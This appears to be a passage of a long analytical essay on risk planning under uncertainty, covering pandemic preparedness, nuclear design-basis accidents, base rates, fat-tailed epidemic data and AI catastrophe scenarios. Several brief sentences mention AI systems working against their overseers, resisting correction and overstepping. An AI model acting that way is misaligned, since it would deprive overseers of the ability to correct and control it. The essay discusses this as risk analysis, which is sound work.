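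Her second criticism is about the influenza scenario, which left out the effect of any countermeasures because officials thought it too hard to predict for an unknown virus. Leaving it out is a defensible way to measure a threat, but officials went on to treat the illness and deaths as unavoidable. They planned for hospital beds and mortuaries and gave little thought to stopping the spread. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of doctrine. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He accepted that the government had thought too little about halting a pandemic, but thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

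For the emerging disease, officials assumed the opposite, that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. They had thus planned for a pandemic that nobody could stop and an outbreak that was easy to stop. In early 2020, Britain had no system for the case in between, which was tracing contacts when a disease had already spread across the country. No one had assessed the harm that a drastic response might do, either. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020.

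Hallett's third criticism was that officials gave too much weight to likelihood. She agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the system in 2021, that likelihood is too hard to estimate to be the main basis for setting priorities. By contrast, Mark Sedwill, the former head of the civil service, told the inquiry that in early 2020 the government was preoccupied with whether the reasonable worst case would happen and paid too little attention to what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World.

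Both complaints can be right, because Hallett was writing about planning and Sedwill about an outbreak already under way, when data were arriving every day. But planners still have to consider likelihood, or they would end up planning for a virus that kills half the population. A low probability threshold can screen out fanciful scenarios without anyone deciding whether a disaster has a 1% or a 3% chance. Ranking the remaining scenarios by probability requires much more precision, which the experts said in 2013 they could not provide.

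Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, replied that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The system was meant to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly to whatever happened. She said that working through several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her staff "did not realistically have the capacity". Her general point is fair, since every added scenario takes money and attention. But adding one coronavirus pandemic to the list is much less than planning for everything, and officials can adapt only the capabilities they already have. There may also have been no SARS plan to fall back on. The national risk assessments had said for years that one existed, but Hallett was not satisfied that it ever had.

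She recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a range of scenarios for each risk, including the effects of several emergencies at once and ways to prevent the emergency. The government's 2022 assessment had already included more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases and guidance on vulnerable groups, but apparently nothing on how risks interact. The public risk register of August 2023 describes a pandemic caused by an unspecified respiratory pathogen, with up to 840,000 deaths. That scenario no longer depends on influenza, but it still assumes that nobody acts to slow the disease.

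### The American worst-case rule

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before a major project. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, issued a rule for cases where an agency lacked important information and could not obtain it, or could do so only at exorbitant cost. If the agency wanted to go ahead anyway, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was.

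CEQ had asked agencies for a probability but set no minimum, and lawsuits followed over how far agencies had to go. In one, over a proposed oil port in Texas, a court required an analysis of a supertanker losing its entire cargo. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, defended the rule, which he had helped write as CEQ's general counsel. He argued that it merely directed professional study to consequences that were "improbable but unfortunately not inconceivable". That aim is reasonable, but the phrase "not inconceivable" rules out almost nothing.

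CEQ first tried to add a limit. In 1983 it proposed guidance under which the duty would apply only above some initial level of probability. Critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters, the very cases for which the rule existed, and CEQ withdrew the proposal. In 1986 it abolished the worst-case requirement altogether, on the ground that it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", as CEQ (1986) explained. Some objectors suspected that agencies disliked the rule because it made them admit the possible harm from their own projects. CEQ answered that such an analysis was possible but was a poor way to deal with missing information. (Of the 184 comments on its plan, 81 came from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups.)

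Under the new rule, an agency had to disclose that information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible effects using generally accepted scientific methods. Agencies still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis had scientific support and did not rest on "pure conjecture". They also had to report responsible opposing views. They no longer had to say how probable the harm was, though CEQ encouraged them to do so when they had fairly reliable data.

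*Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, a law review note that supported the change, describes the new test as a qualitative probability threshold. CEQ instead described scientific credibility as a standard for the evidence an agency used. The difference matters for new technologies. Engineers can have excellent evidence about how a dam might fail and still think failure very unlikely. An untried technology may be fairly likely to cause serious harm even though nobody has yet done the research that would reveal it. A probability threshold would exclude the dam failure and include the technology's harm, if anyone could estimate the probabilities, while a test of evidence would do the reverse.

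The courts took three more years to accept the change. The US Forest Service had approved a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. Its own staff thought development might shrink the local mule deer herd by 15%, but the state's game department warned of a loss of more than 50%. A federal appeals court ruled that if the Forest Service could not get adequate information, it had to analyse the worst case, even though CEQ had dropped that requirement. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that the Act itself had never required a worst-case analysis and that CEQ had good reason to stop agencies from overemphasising highly speculative harms.

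The justices also noted that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it meant losing the entire herd, provided the agency had first examined the consequences. The Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Even under the 1978 rule, an agency had to describe and weigh the worst case but could still go ahead with the project. A worst-case default is stricter because it determines what officials must assume. CEQ's replacement rule remained in force, with amendments, until CEQ withdrew all its regulations under the Act in 2025.

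### Accidents that a reactor must survive

Engineers need a more definite target than "plausible" or "credible", because they have to decide, for instance, how thick to make a wall. In the early years of nuclear power, American regulators asked designers to consider the "maximum credible accident". This grew into the *design-basis accident*, a specified accident that a plant must be able to withstand without endangering the public. The standard example is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. To pass, a designer has to show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), even if a piece of safety equipment failed at the same moment.

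Regulators classed less likely events as "beyond design basis" and for a long time required much less protection against them. They also tended to assume that a plant able to survive the biggest pipe break could cope with smaller ones. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and water leaked out slowly. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. Planning for a large pipe break had been poor preparation for other leaks, just as planning for influenza was later poor preparation for other pandemics.

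At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the design basis was too low. The plant's designers allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. By 2009 the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had raised the figure to 6.1 metres. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres if a great earthquake struck off that stretch of coast, as government seismologists thought possible. Managers asked for further study and did not build new defences. On 11 March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site, where reactors 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above the sea, and three of those reactors melted down.

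The flood also exposed a weakness in the method. Designers had provided spare generators in case one broke down, but the water disabled nearly all of them at once, along with the switchgear that distributed their power. Under Japan's safety guidelines, designers did not have to consider a long loss of all mains and generator power, because someone could be expected to repair the supply. One air-cooled generator on slightly higher ground kept running and supplied enough power to save reactors 5 and 6.

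TEPCO set Fukushima's tsunami limit too low and ignored evidence that should have led it to raise the limit. A higher sea wall might have prevented the disaster, but a larger wave could still have overtopped it, and a plant that is safe up to a certain wave height can fail completely just above it. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis. Operators had to be able to keep the fuel cool after losing all mains and generator power as well as normal access to cooling water, whatever natural disaster caused the loss. They bought portable pumps and generators and stored them where one event was unlikely to destroy them all.

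This approach starts from the function a plant must not lose, so nobody has to guess how high the next wave will be. Some protections for AI work the same way. A developer that runs its own model can switch it off in response to a misuse that nobody predicted, as long as somebody notices in time.

### Writing scenarios for AI harms

The list of possible AI disasters is incomplete, whereas pandemic planners could study earlier pandemics and reactor designers knew which pipes might break. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that the incomplete list is a more basic obstacle than missing probabilities, because analysts cannot assign a probability to an event that nobody has described. It also warns against the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that the worst event so far is the worst possible. OpenAI built its test for overstepping only after the Hugging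 Face break-in, so the test covers a kind of failure that people had already seen.

Their model is an exercise that the US Treasury runs with companies that insure against terrorism. One round described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a given wind speed and direction. No such attack has happened. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

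Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this for AI repeatedly, estimating probabilities as well as losses. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer, first writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order and under what circumstances. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks professionally, then estimates how often such an event might occur and how much damage it would do. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real incidents and update their estimates of those. The agency then combines the figures for imagined and observed events into one risk estimate, publishes it with the story, and starts on another story.

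The central calculation is an expected value. Suppose, with invented figures, that underwriters estimate a 1 in 500 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would cost $20 billion. This adds $40 million a year to the estimated risk. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who does not speculate systematically and picks up only a fraction π of each imagined risk. If the underwriters' rate is λ and their average loss is ξ, that analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ. With π at one quarter, the shortfall is $30 million a year.

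But the formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, so it cannot show that the estimate is right. If the true chance of the attack were 1 in 50,000, the correct figure would be $0.4 million a year. The underwriters' estimate would then be 100 times the correct figure, and the unspeculative analyst's only 25 times. In the basic model, Carpenter and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the underwriters' errors average zero. They drop that assumption in an extension. There they accept that over-anxious underwriters could push an estimate high enough that a regulator would ban or delay a technology, and that an analyst who had never heard the story might avoid the mistake.

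The main safeguard is to keep the people who write the scenarios apart from the underwriters who judge how likely they are. Someone who has spent weeks on a scenario may come to believe it, whereas an underwriter seeing it for the first time can give it a probability close to zero. This is sensible, and the British health department, which designed its own disease scenarios, could have used such a check. How well it works depends on whether underwriters are good at recognising exaggerated threats, which is an assumption of the model.

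The proposal also deals with one of Hallett's complaints. The stories that Carpenter and colleagues consider most useful have at least one turning point, where a different action would have prevented or reduced the disaster. In their AI example, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 New York subway passengers to it. A monitoring system could have flagged the terrorist's questions to the model, and the authorities could then have checked laboratories for the ingredients. From such a story, a planner learns where to intervene as well as how many people might be hurt.

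Nobody has yet tried the full procedure. *Dark Speculation* consists of a mathematical model and two illustrations, the Atlanta bomb and the subway attack, and reports no underwriter's estimate for either. The Treasury exercise is a precedent for only half of the method, because insurers estimated their losses if the bomb went off but did not have to estimate how likely it was. Details such as the street and the wind help insurers estimate a loss, but adding them makes the probability harder to estimate. Each added detail makes a story less probable, and the chance of that bomb on that corner at that hour is practically nil. Underwriters would therefore have to price a whole class of similar attacks, and their answers would vary widely depending on how broadly they defined that class. Carpenter and colleagues raise the question of which details matter for such estimates but do not settle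 it.

They acknowledge other limits. Their model treats catastrophes as independent events, though one newly discovered method of attack may lead to a series of them. Writers may keep producing variations on dramatic or familiar stories. Published scenarios could teach attackers, or help an AI system working against its overseers choose an action they had not thought of. Some scenarios would therefore have to stay secret, which would make them harder for outsiders to check. An agency with many scenarios on file may also become overconfident about whatever they leave out. Carpenter and colleagues also caution that an imagined end of the world should not by itself justify the strictest possible regulation.

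They suggest that trying the method is the best way to find out whether it is useful. People could start writing the stories now, and even stories that no underwriter has priced might reveal missing safeguards. A story about contact tracing in a nationwide epidemic could have done this in Britain. The probabilities will be harder to get, because underwriters usually start with past claims and there are none for an AI-assisted attack on a subway.

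## Base rates when there is little history

An underwriter with no past claims for AI-assisted attacks can still use a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a group of similar past cases, called the *reference class*. The size of this class varies widely, from the millions of house fires that insurers can count to the three influenza pandemics that British officials relied on.

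### Three pandemics in a hundred years

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first briefing included a note from Clara Swinson, the official in charge of global and public health. The note, which Hallett quotes, put the annual likelihood of an influenza pandemic at 3%, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century", and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths.

Three pandemics in a hundred years make 3% a year the best single estimate, but chance could easily have produced a different count. A rate of 0.6 pandemics per century would still produce three or more in about one century in forty, and a rate of 8.8 would produce three or fewer about as often. By the usual 95% standard, the record is therefore compatible with anything from roughly 0.6% to 8.8% a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic could be anywhere from 6% to 60%, compared with the 26%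 implied by the official figure.

The estimate also depends on which pandemics and years are counted. Hallett's list of major outbreaks has five pandemics that began in the twentieth century, because it includes HIV and a mild influenza pandemic in 1977. Swinson's note stopped counting in 2000, which left out the swine flu of 2009. Adding that pandemic to the original three, and the extra years to the hundred, gives about 3.4% a year. Such choices move the estimate between 3% and 5%, so they matter less than the uncertainty from having so few events.

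Multiplying the note's two figures does not give an expected death toll, because the 3% covers every pandemic, including mild ones, while the 750,000 describes only a very bad one. The product is 22,500 deaths a year. By Hallett's figures, the three pandemics behind the 3% killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK, which is about 2,700 deaths a year over the century, or roughly an eighth of the multiplied figure. The population has grown by about half since 1918, which would raise the toll of a similar pandemic today, but by far less than eightfold.

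To calculate an expected toll, officials would need the chance of a pandemic at each level of severity. If one pandemic in thirty (an invented figure) killed 750,000 people, the annual chance of such a pandemic would be 0.1%, and it would add 750 deaths a year to the average. Officials cannot get the real proportion from the historical record. None of the three pandemics came close to 750,000 deaths, but even if 63% of all pandemics were that severe, three in a row would all kill fewer people than that about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

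### When nothing has happened yet

Officials had no confirmed coronavirus pandemics to count, although Hallett lists a coronavirus as a possible cause of the "Russian flu" of 1889. Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases called the *rule of three*. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest probability consistent with the record at the 95% confidence level.

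For a century without a coronavirus pandemic, the bound is 3% a year. That is also the official estimate for influenza, so the lack of past coronavirus pandemics gave officials no good reason to treat one as much less likely than an influenza pandemic. They also had near misses to consider in SARS and two outbreaks of MERS. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on infectious disease, told the inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020, though he said so after the event.

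The rule of three gives only an upper bound. For a single estimate, the usual formula is *Laplace's rule of succession*. After s events in n trials, it estimates the chance of an event in the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2). The formula follows from assuming that, before any evidence, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With three pandemics in a hundred years, the estimated chance of one in the next year is 4/102, or 3.9%, and with none it is 1/102, or about 1%.

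People have used AI widely for about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In that time, AI has not caused a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills thousands of people. If we treat each year as a trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 75% on the annual chance of a catastrophe. The rule is rough for so few trials, and the exact bound is 53%. Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of 1/6, or 17%.

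These numbers contain almost no information about AI. The 17% comes mostly from the starting assumption, which put the chance of a catastrophe in the first year at one half. The same method would give 17% for a board game that had been on sale for four years without a catastrophe. The rule-of-three bound would fall to 1% a year only after 300 years without a catastrophe.

Counting uses of AI instead of years does not help much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people have held ten billion conversations with AI models and none has led to a catastrophe. The bound is then three in ten billion per conversation, which looks reassuring. But if people hold another ten billion conversations next year, that bound still allows for three catastrophes. (Testers who count a model's failures over repeated runs face the same arithmetic, but they can at least pay for more runs.)

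Both formulas also assume that every trial carries the same risk. But the risk may rise as models gain new abilities, or fall if safeguards improve faster than capabilities. The chatbots of 2022 could not do what GPT-6 Astra can, and OpenAI reported only in September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack. By early December, the safety record of models with that ability covered about three months.

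Smaller incidents are easier to count than catastrophes. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but not catastrophic, and with more incidents like it, officials could estimate how often they happen. To estimate the rate of catastrophes from that, they would also need to know how many such incidents occur for every catastrophe, which nobody knows for AI.

### Choosing a reference class for AI

If AI's own record is too short, officials can use the longer record of something similar. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for this general approach in the 1970s. Kahneman had belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making, and its members expected to finish in about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known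 this but had not used it in his own forecast, and the team ended up taking eight years.

Kahneman distinguished the *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of one's own case, from the *outside view*, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. In his data, rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planned. British transport guidance from 2004 used such figures to correct budgets. Rail planners who would accept only a 20% chance of an overrun were to add 57% to their estimate.

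The outside view has an advantage for new technologies because the record of past cases includes problems that nobody foresaw, while a detailed analysis of one case can include only the problems that somebody has thought of. But Flyvbjerg had more than 250 transport projects to learn from, and everyone agreed that a new railway should be compared with earlier ones. People don't agree on which past cases a new AI capability should be compared with.

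Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any single thing belongs to many classes at once, and that an outcome may be common in one and rare in another. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. With AI, the narrow classes have no statistics, and the classes that do have them are so broad that their relevance is in doubt. People have proposed at least four:

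| Reference class | Its record | Default it suggests | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Faults are common and usually cheap to repair, but a few have spread worldwide within hours | Typical case, with repairs after release | Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas AI models acquire abilities in training that nobody specified |
| General-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity | Large benefits, many local accidents, and some harms that took generations to notice | Typical case, with rules for particular uses | They spread over decades, which gave people time to adapt |
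| Dangerous pathogens | Most outbreaks die out, but a few kill millions | Worst case, with containment before release | Pathogens spread without human help and bring their hosts no benefit |
| A new species of intelligent agent | Other human species disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread | Severe harm, even as the typical case | There are very few cases, scientists dispute the causes, and people design AI systems |

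The usual contrast between the two defaults does not hold in the last row. For anyone who compares AI to a new species, even the typical outcome is a disaster for those already there. Two officials who compare AI to different things could therefore both favour a typical-case default and still disagree completely about what to do.

One way to choose a reference class is to ask what makes each class dangerous and whether AI shares that feature. Pathogens are dangerous largely because they multiply and nobody can recall them. A model that runs only on its developer's computers can be more like ordinary software in this respect, since the developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, the pathogen comparison fits better. How well the comparison with a new species fits depends on how far AI systems pursue their own goals and resist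 correction. So the right class may differ between models, and even between two ways of releasing the same model.

Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo advised managers who were investing in an unfamiliar technology to study several imperfect sets of comparable cases. This is sensible, but averaging the results does not resolve the disagreement between them. Suppose an official gives 90% weight to a class in which the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and 10% weight to a class in which it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 900. If the official gives the dangerous class only 1% weight, the average falls to about 1 in 5,000. The estimate depends almost entirely on the weight given to the more dangerous class, and base rates cannot determine that weight.

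### What a fat tail does to the average

Even when everyone agrees on the reference class, its average may be a poor guide. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, about 65 times higher. The Black Death alone accounts for nearly two-fifths of the deaths on the list, and without it the mean drops to 3 million. The list dates from April 2020 and includes 133,500 deaths from Covid-19. Replacing that figure with the later estimate of 22 million raises the mean to about 5.2 million.

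Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the largest epidemics follow a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by a constant factor. They estimated that an epidemic that kills ten times as many people is only about four times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more than twice as much to the average death toll as the step before. If there were no upper limit on size, the average would be infinite.

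An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb set the limit at 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020. They rescaled the data so that this limit lay at infinity, fitted the curve, and converted the result back. This raised the estimated mean from 4.9 million to 7 million because the new estimate accounts for epidemics larger than any in the record.

Historical death tolls are unreliable, so *Tail risk of contagious diseases* repeated its analysis 10,000 times with each toll randomly raised or lowered by up to 20%, and another 10,000 times with up to seven epidemics missing. The tail stayed fat throughout, but 72 epidemics are a small sample. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the data and found a power law possible but not proven. A lognormal curve, whose tail eventually thins out faster, fitted about equally well.

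The two curves give similar results except for the most extreme events, for which there is the least data, so the choice between them mainly affects how much weight to give a disaster larger than any on record. Under either curve, the mean is far above the typical epidemic, and an official who plans for the median will be badly unprepared for the worst cases.

The cut-off at 1,000 deaths excludes SARS, MERS and the many outbreaks that ended sooner. The mean of 4.9 million therefore applies to epidemics that have already become serious, and would greatly overstate the expected toll of a virus that has just infected its first few people.

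*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It stops at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments changed the course of later epidemics. For each epidemic with a known toll, it measures intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The distribution of intensity has a fat tail, in which an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

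They also found that epidemics did not arrive at a steady rate. The number per year varied ninefold over the period. As a result, the estimated chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza, somewhere in the world in a given year, ranged from about 0.3% to 1.9%. By their calculation, such an event was due about once in 91 years around 1918 but only about once in 400 years at the recent rate. A conventional model with a constant rate gave 235 years for every period, which was wrong for both. If new diseases began to emerge three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider plausible, the interval would shrink from 400 years to 127. (The journal later published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), so these figures are best taken as approximate.)

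Their estimates for Covid-19 show how much a base rate can depend on definitions. Based on actual deaths, the pandemic was roughly a once-in-59-years event. But governments had acted to slow the disease, and some modelling suggested that without these measures, up to eight times as many people would have died in certain countries. On that basis, it was a once-in-209-years event. British planners also had to choose whether to account for countermeasures, and they left them out of their influenza scenario.

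Cirillo and Taleb conclude that officials should prepare for the extremes rather than the average, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes to withstand the highest seas. The argument is sound, but a fat tail shows only that extreme outcomes deserve weight, not that a particular precaution would work or be worthwhile. No one can yet measure the tail for AI harms, so anyone who assumes they are distributed like epidemics has chosen a reference class without data to support the choice.

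### How often warnings have been wrong

Critics of worst-case assumptions also argue from base rates, saying that many past warnings proved false. Hansen and Tickner examined this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 alleged cases of needless regulation from the literature and from interviews with experts in industry, universities and campaign groups. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

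| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

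The false alarms were food irradiation, the American swine flu scare of 1976, a maize disease that did much less damage than expected in 1971, and saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.

The 1976 swine flu scare began when a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The United States had suffered influenza epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and some scientists believed that they came about every eleven years, so another seemed due. They also thought that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December, after reports linked it to a rare nerve disease. The virus never spread widely. Three epidemics were weak evidence for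 an eleven-year cycle, and a different influenza virus caused a mild pandemic in 1977, two years before the cycle would have predicted one.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate may have been reasonable given what officials knew, and they have a point. A precaution can be worthwhile even if it usually proves unnecessary. In the earlier example of a $50 million delay that prevents a $10 billion loss, the delay is worth its cost when the chance of the loss is 1 in 100, even though it will look like a false alarm 99 times out of 100. The share of warnings that come true is of little use in judging precautions unless one also knows what they cost and what they might have prevented.

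Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, but their count cannot support this. The 88 cases are not a representative sample of warnings, because critics of regulation chose which ones to write about, and most came from a handful of books and articles. The missed hazards in the comparison come largely from the agency's own case studies, which its editors also selected.

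The definition makes false alarms hard to find too, because a case stays unsettled until there is strong evidence that no harm exists, and such evidence is rare. In effect, the review has its own worst-case default, with a demanding departure standard. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. The definition also excludes rules that reduce a real but tiny risk at far too high a cost, which many critics of regulation complain about.

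The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in 2007 that an earlier version of the review labelled many uncertain risks as real, partly because it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. His complaint has some basis, since the published list classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA regards it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they printed the full list so that others could do so.

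Such judgements differ widely on genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Advocates of maximin once cited both as technologies that called for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has since remarked that these examples have aged badly, though he thinks this is a warning about applying the argument to particular cases and not a refutation of it. Hansen and Tickner counted neither as a false alarm. They listed the crops as unsettled and held that critics of the caution over nuclear power had ignored radioactive waste and high costs.

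Nuclear power is the harder case, because Chernobyl and Fukushima happened. Sunstein's view fits the evidence on genetically modified crops better. Farmers have grown them commercially for about thirty years, and in 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no sign that food from them was riskier to eat than other food. Confidence in their safety comes from feeding trials and from knowing what the inserted genes do. The absence of a catastrophe would not justify it alone, because by the rule of three, thirty years without one are still consistent with an annual chance of up to 10%. Laplace similarly applied his rule of succession to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, then added that anyone who understands why it rises can be far more certain than the count of past sunrises alone would justify.

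## How accurate forecasts of epidemics and of AI have been

People who know how a virus spreads, or how AI models improve, should be able to make better forecasts than they could by only counting past events. Officials often ask them for forecasts, and enough of these can now be checked to show how accurate they were. Many people cite poor forecasts as a reason to plan for the worst case by default. Whether they are a good reason depends on the kind of mistakes forecasters make.

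### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

A *forecast* describes what someone expects to happen, while a *scenario* describes what would happen under stated conditions, which may never hold. Britain's 2009 planning figure for swine flu deaths was a scenario that many people read as a forecast. Anyone can check a forecast against what later happens, but can check a scenario this way only if its conditions held.

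Many epidemic scenarios assume that nobody changes their behaviour, but publishing one gives people a reason to change it. On 30 June 2020 Anthony Fauci, a senior US government expert on infectious diseases, warned that new Covid-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) argues against judging this warning by its accuracy, because it described what could happen if people failed to act. Recorded cases stayed below 80,000 a day that summer and passed 100,000 a day in November.

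The argument is sound, but anyone whose prediction fails can use it. To make it convincing, a forecaster has to show that people did act, and acted early enough to explain the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

### Four epidemics

The American decision to vaccinate against swine flu in 1976 rested on almost no forecasting, as the advisory committee that recommended it concluded only that a pandemic was possible. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the committee was worried because the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Another worry was that vaccine makers were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised their eggs, after which they could not have restarted production for months. Officials therefore had to decide quickly whether to make a vaccine,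 but they could have waited before giving it to anyone, and one committee member proposed stockpiling it. The most serious attempt to poll scientists came in early autumn, about six months after the decision.

The pandemic never came. The vaccination programme did not prevent it, because vaccination began in October and the virus had shown no sign of spreading beyond Fort Dix since February. Later studies linked the vaccine to about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases among the 40 million vaccinated. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review that the next health secretary commissioned, describes how public health authorities steadily lost credibility. Neustadt and Fineberg thought specialists had been too confident in theories built on little evidence, and that officials had treated making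 the vaccine and using it as a single decision, without settling what would make them reconsider.

Sencer lost his job as head of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) over the programme, but he and Millar still held that it is "better to err on the side of overreaction" when lives are at stake. The memo to the health secretary had similarly said that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. But the vaccine also made some people ill, and the argument works only if a needless precaution wastes nothing but money.

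Forecasters of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) had the opposite problem, because their data fit too many possible outcomes. People caught this fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. When British doctors identified it in 1996, nobody knew how long after infection symptoms appeared, so the early cases could have been most of the epidemic or a small fraction of it. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated in *Nature* that the data were consistent with a total of anywhere from 63 to 136,000 cases, and the UK has had 178.

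By 2010 the main wave of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease was over, but modellers thought another might follow. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) projected a peak of about 11 cases a year, with a 95% range of 1 to 65. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median forecast in 2010 was 390 further cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000. Fewer than ten cases have followed, and none since 2016.

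Nearly all the patients with variant CJD had a version of one gene that about 40% of people share. The forecast was for a second wave among the other 60%, after a longer incubation, and among people infected by blood from silent carriers. Surveys of stored appendixes had found an abnormal protein in one sample per 2,000 to 4,000, which would mean 15,000 to 30,000 carriers in a country of 60 million. But pathologists also found the protein in samples from before 1980 and from people born after the food controls of 1996, so it is unclear what those surveys measured. Precautions do not explain the forecast's error, because blood services had been removing white cells from donated blood since 1999, eleven years before the forecast was made.

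Roberts and colleagues now put the average number of further cases at 2.7 and the chance of there being none at 48%. When they tested their method using only the cases up to 2006, it predicted about 7 cases for 2007 to 2023, fewer than the 18 that occurred. The older forecast was much too high.

The best-known Ebola forecast came from the CDC, which projected in late September 2014 that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. The two countries reported about 25,000 over the whole epidemic. In a second scenario in the same CDC paper, 70% of patients were in treatment centres or otherwise isolated by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by January. Other modellers also projected far more cases than were reported. *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia* gives a median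 of 130,862 cases in Liberia alone by the end of 2014 under baseline conditions.

A small error in the estimated rate of spread soon becomes a large error in the forecast number of cases. Each patient infected about 1.4 others in September and fewer than one by December, according to United Nations figures in *Understanding Ebola*. If each patient continues to infect 1.4 others, the ninth round of infection, after roughly four and a half months, is about 21 times as large as the starting group (1.4⁹). At 1.6, it is 69 times as large.

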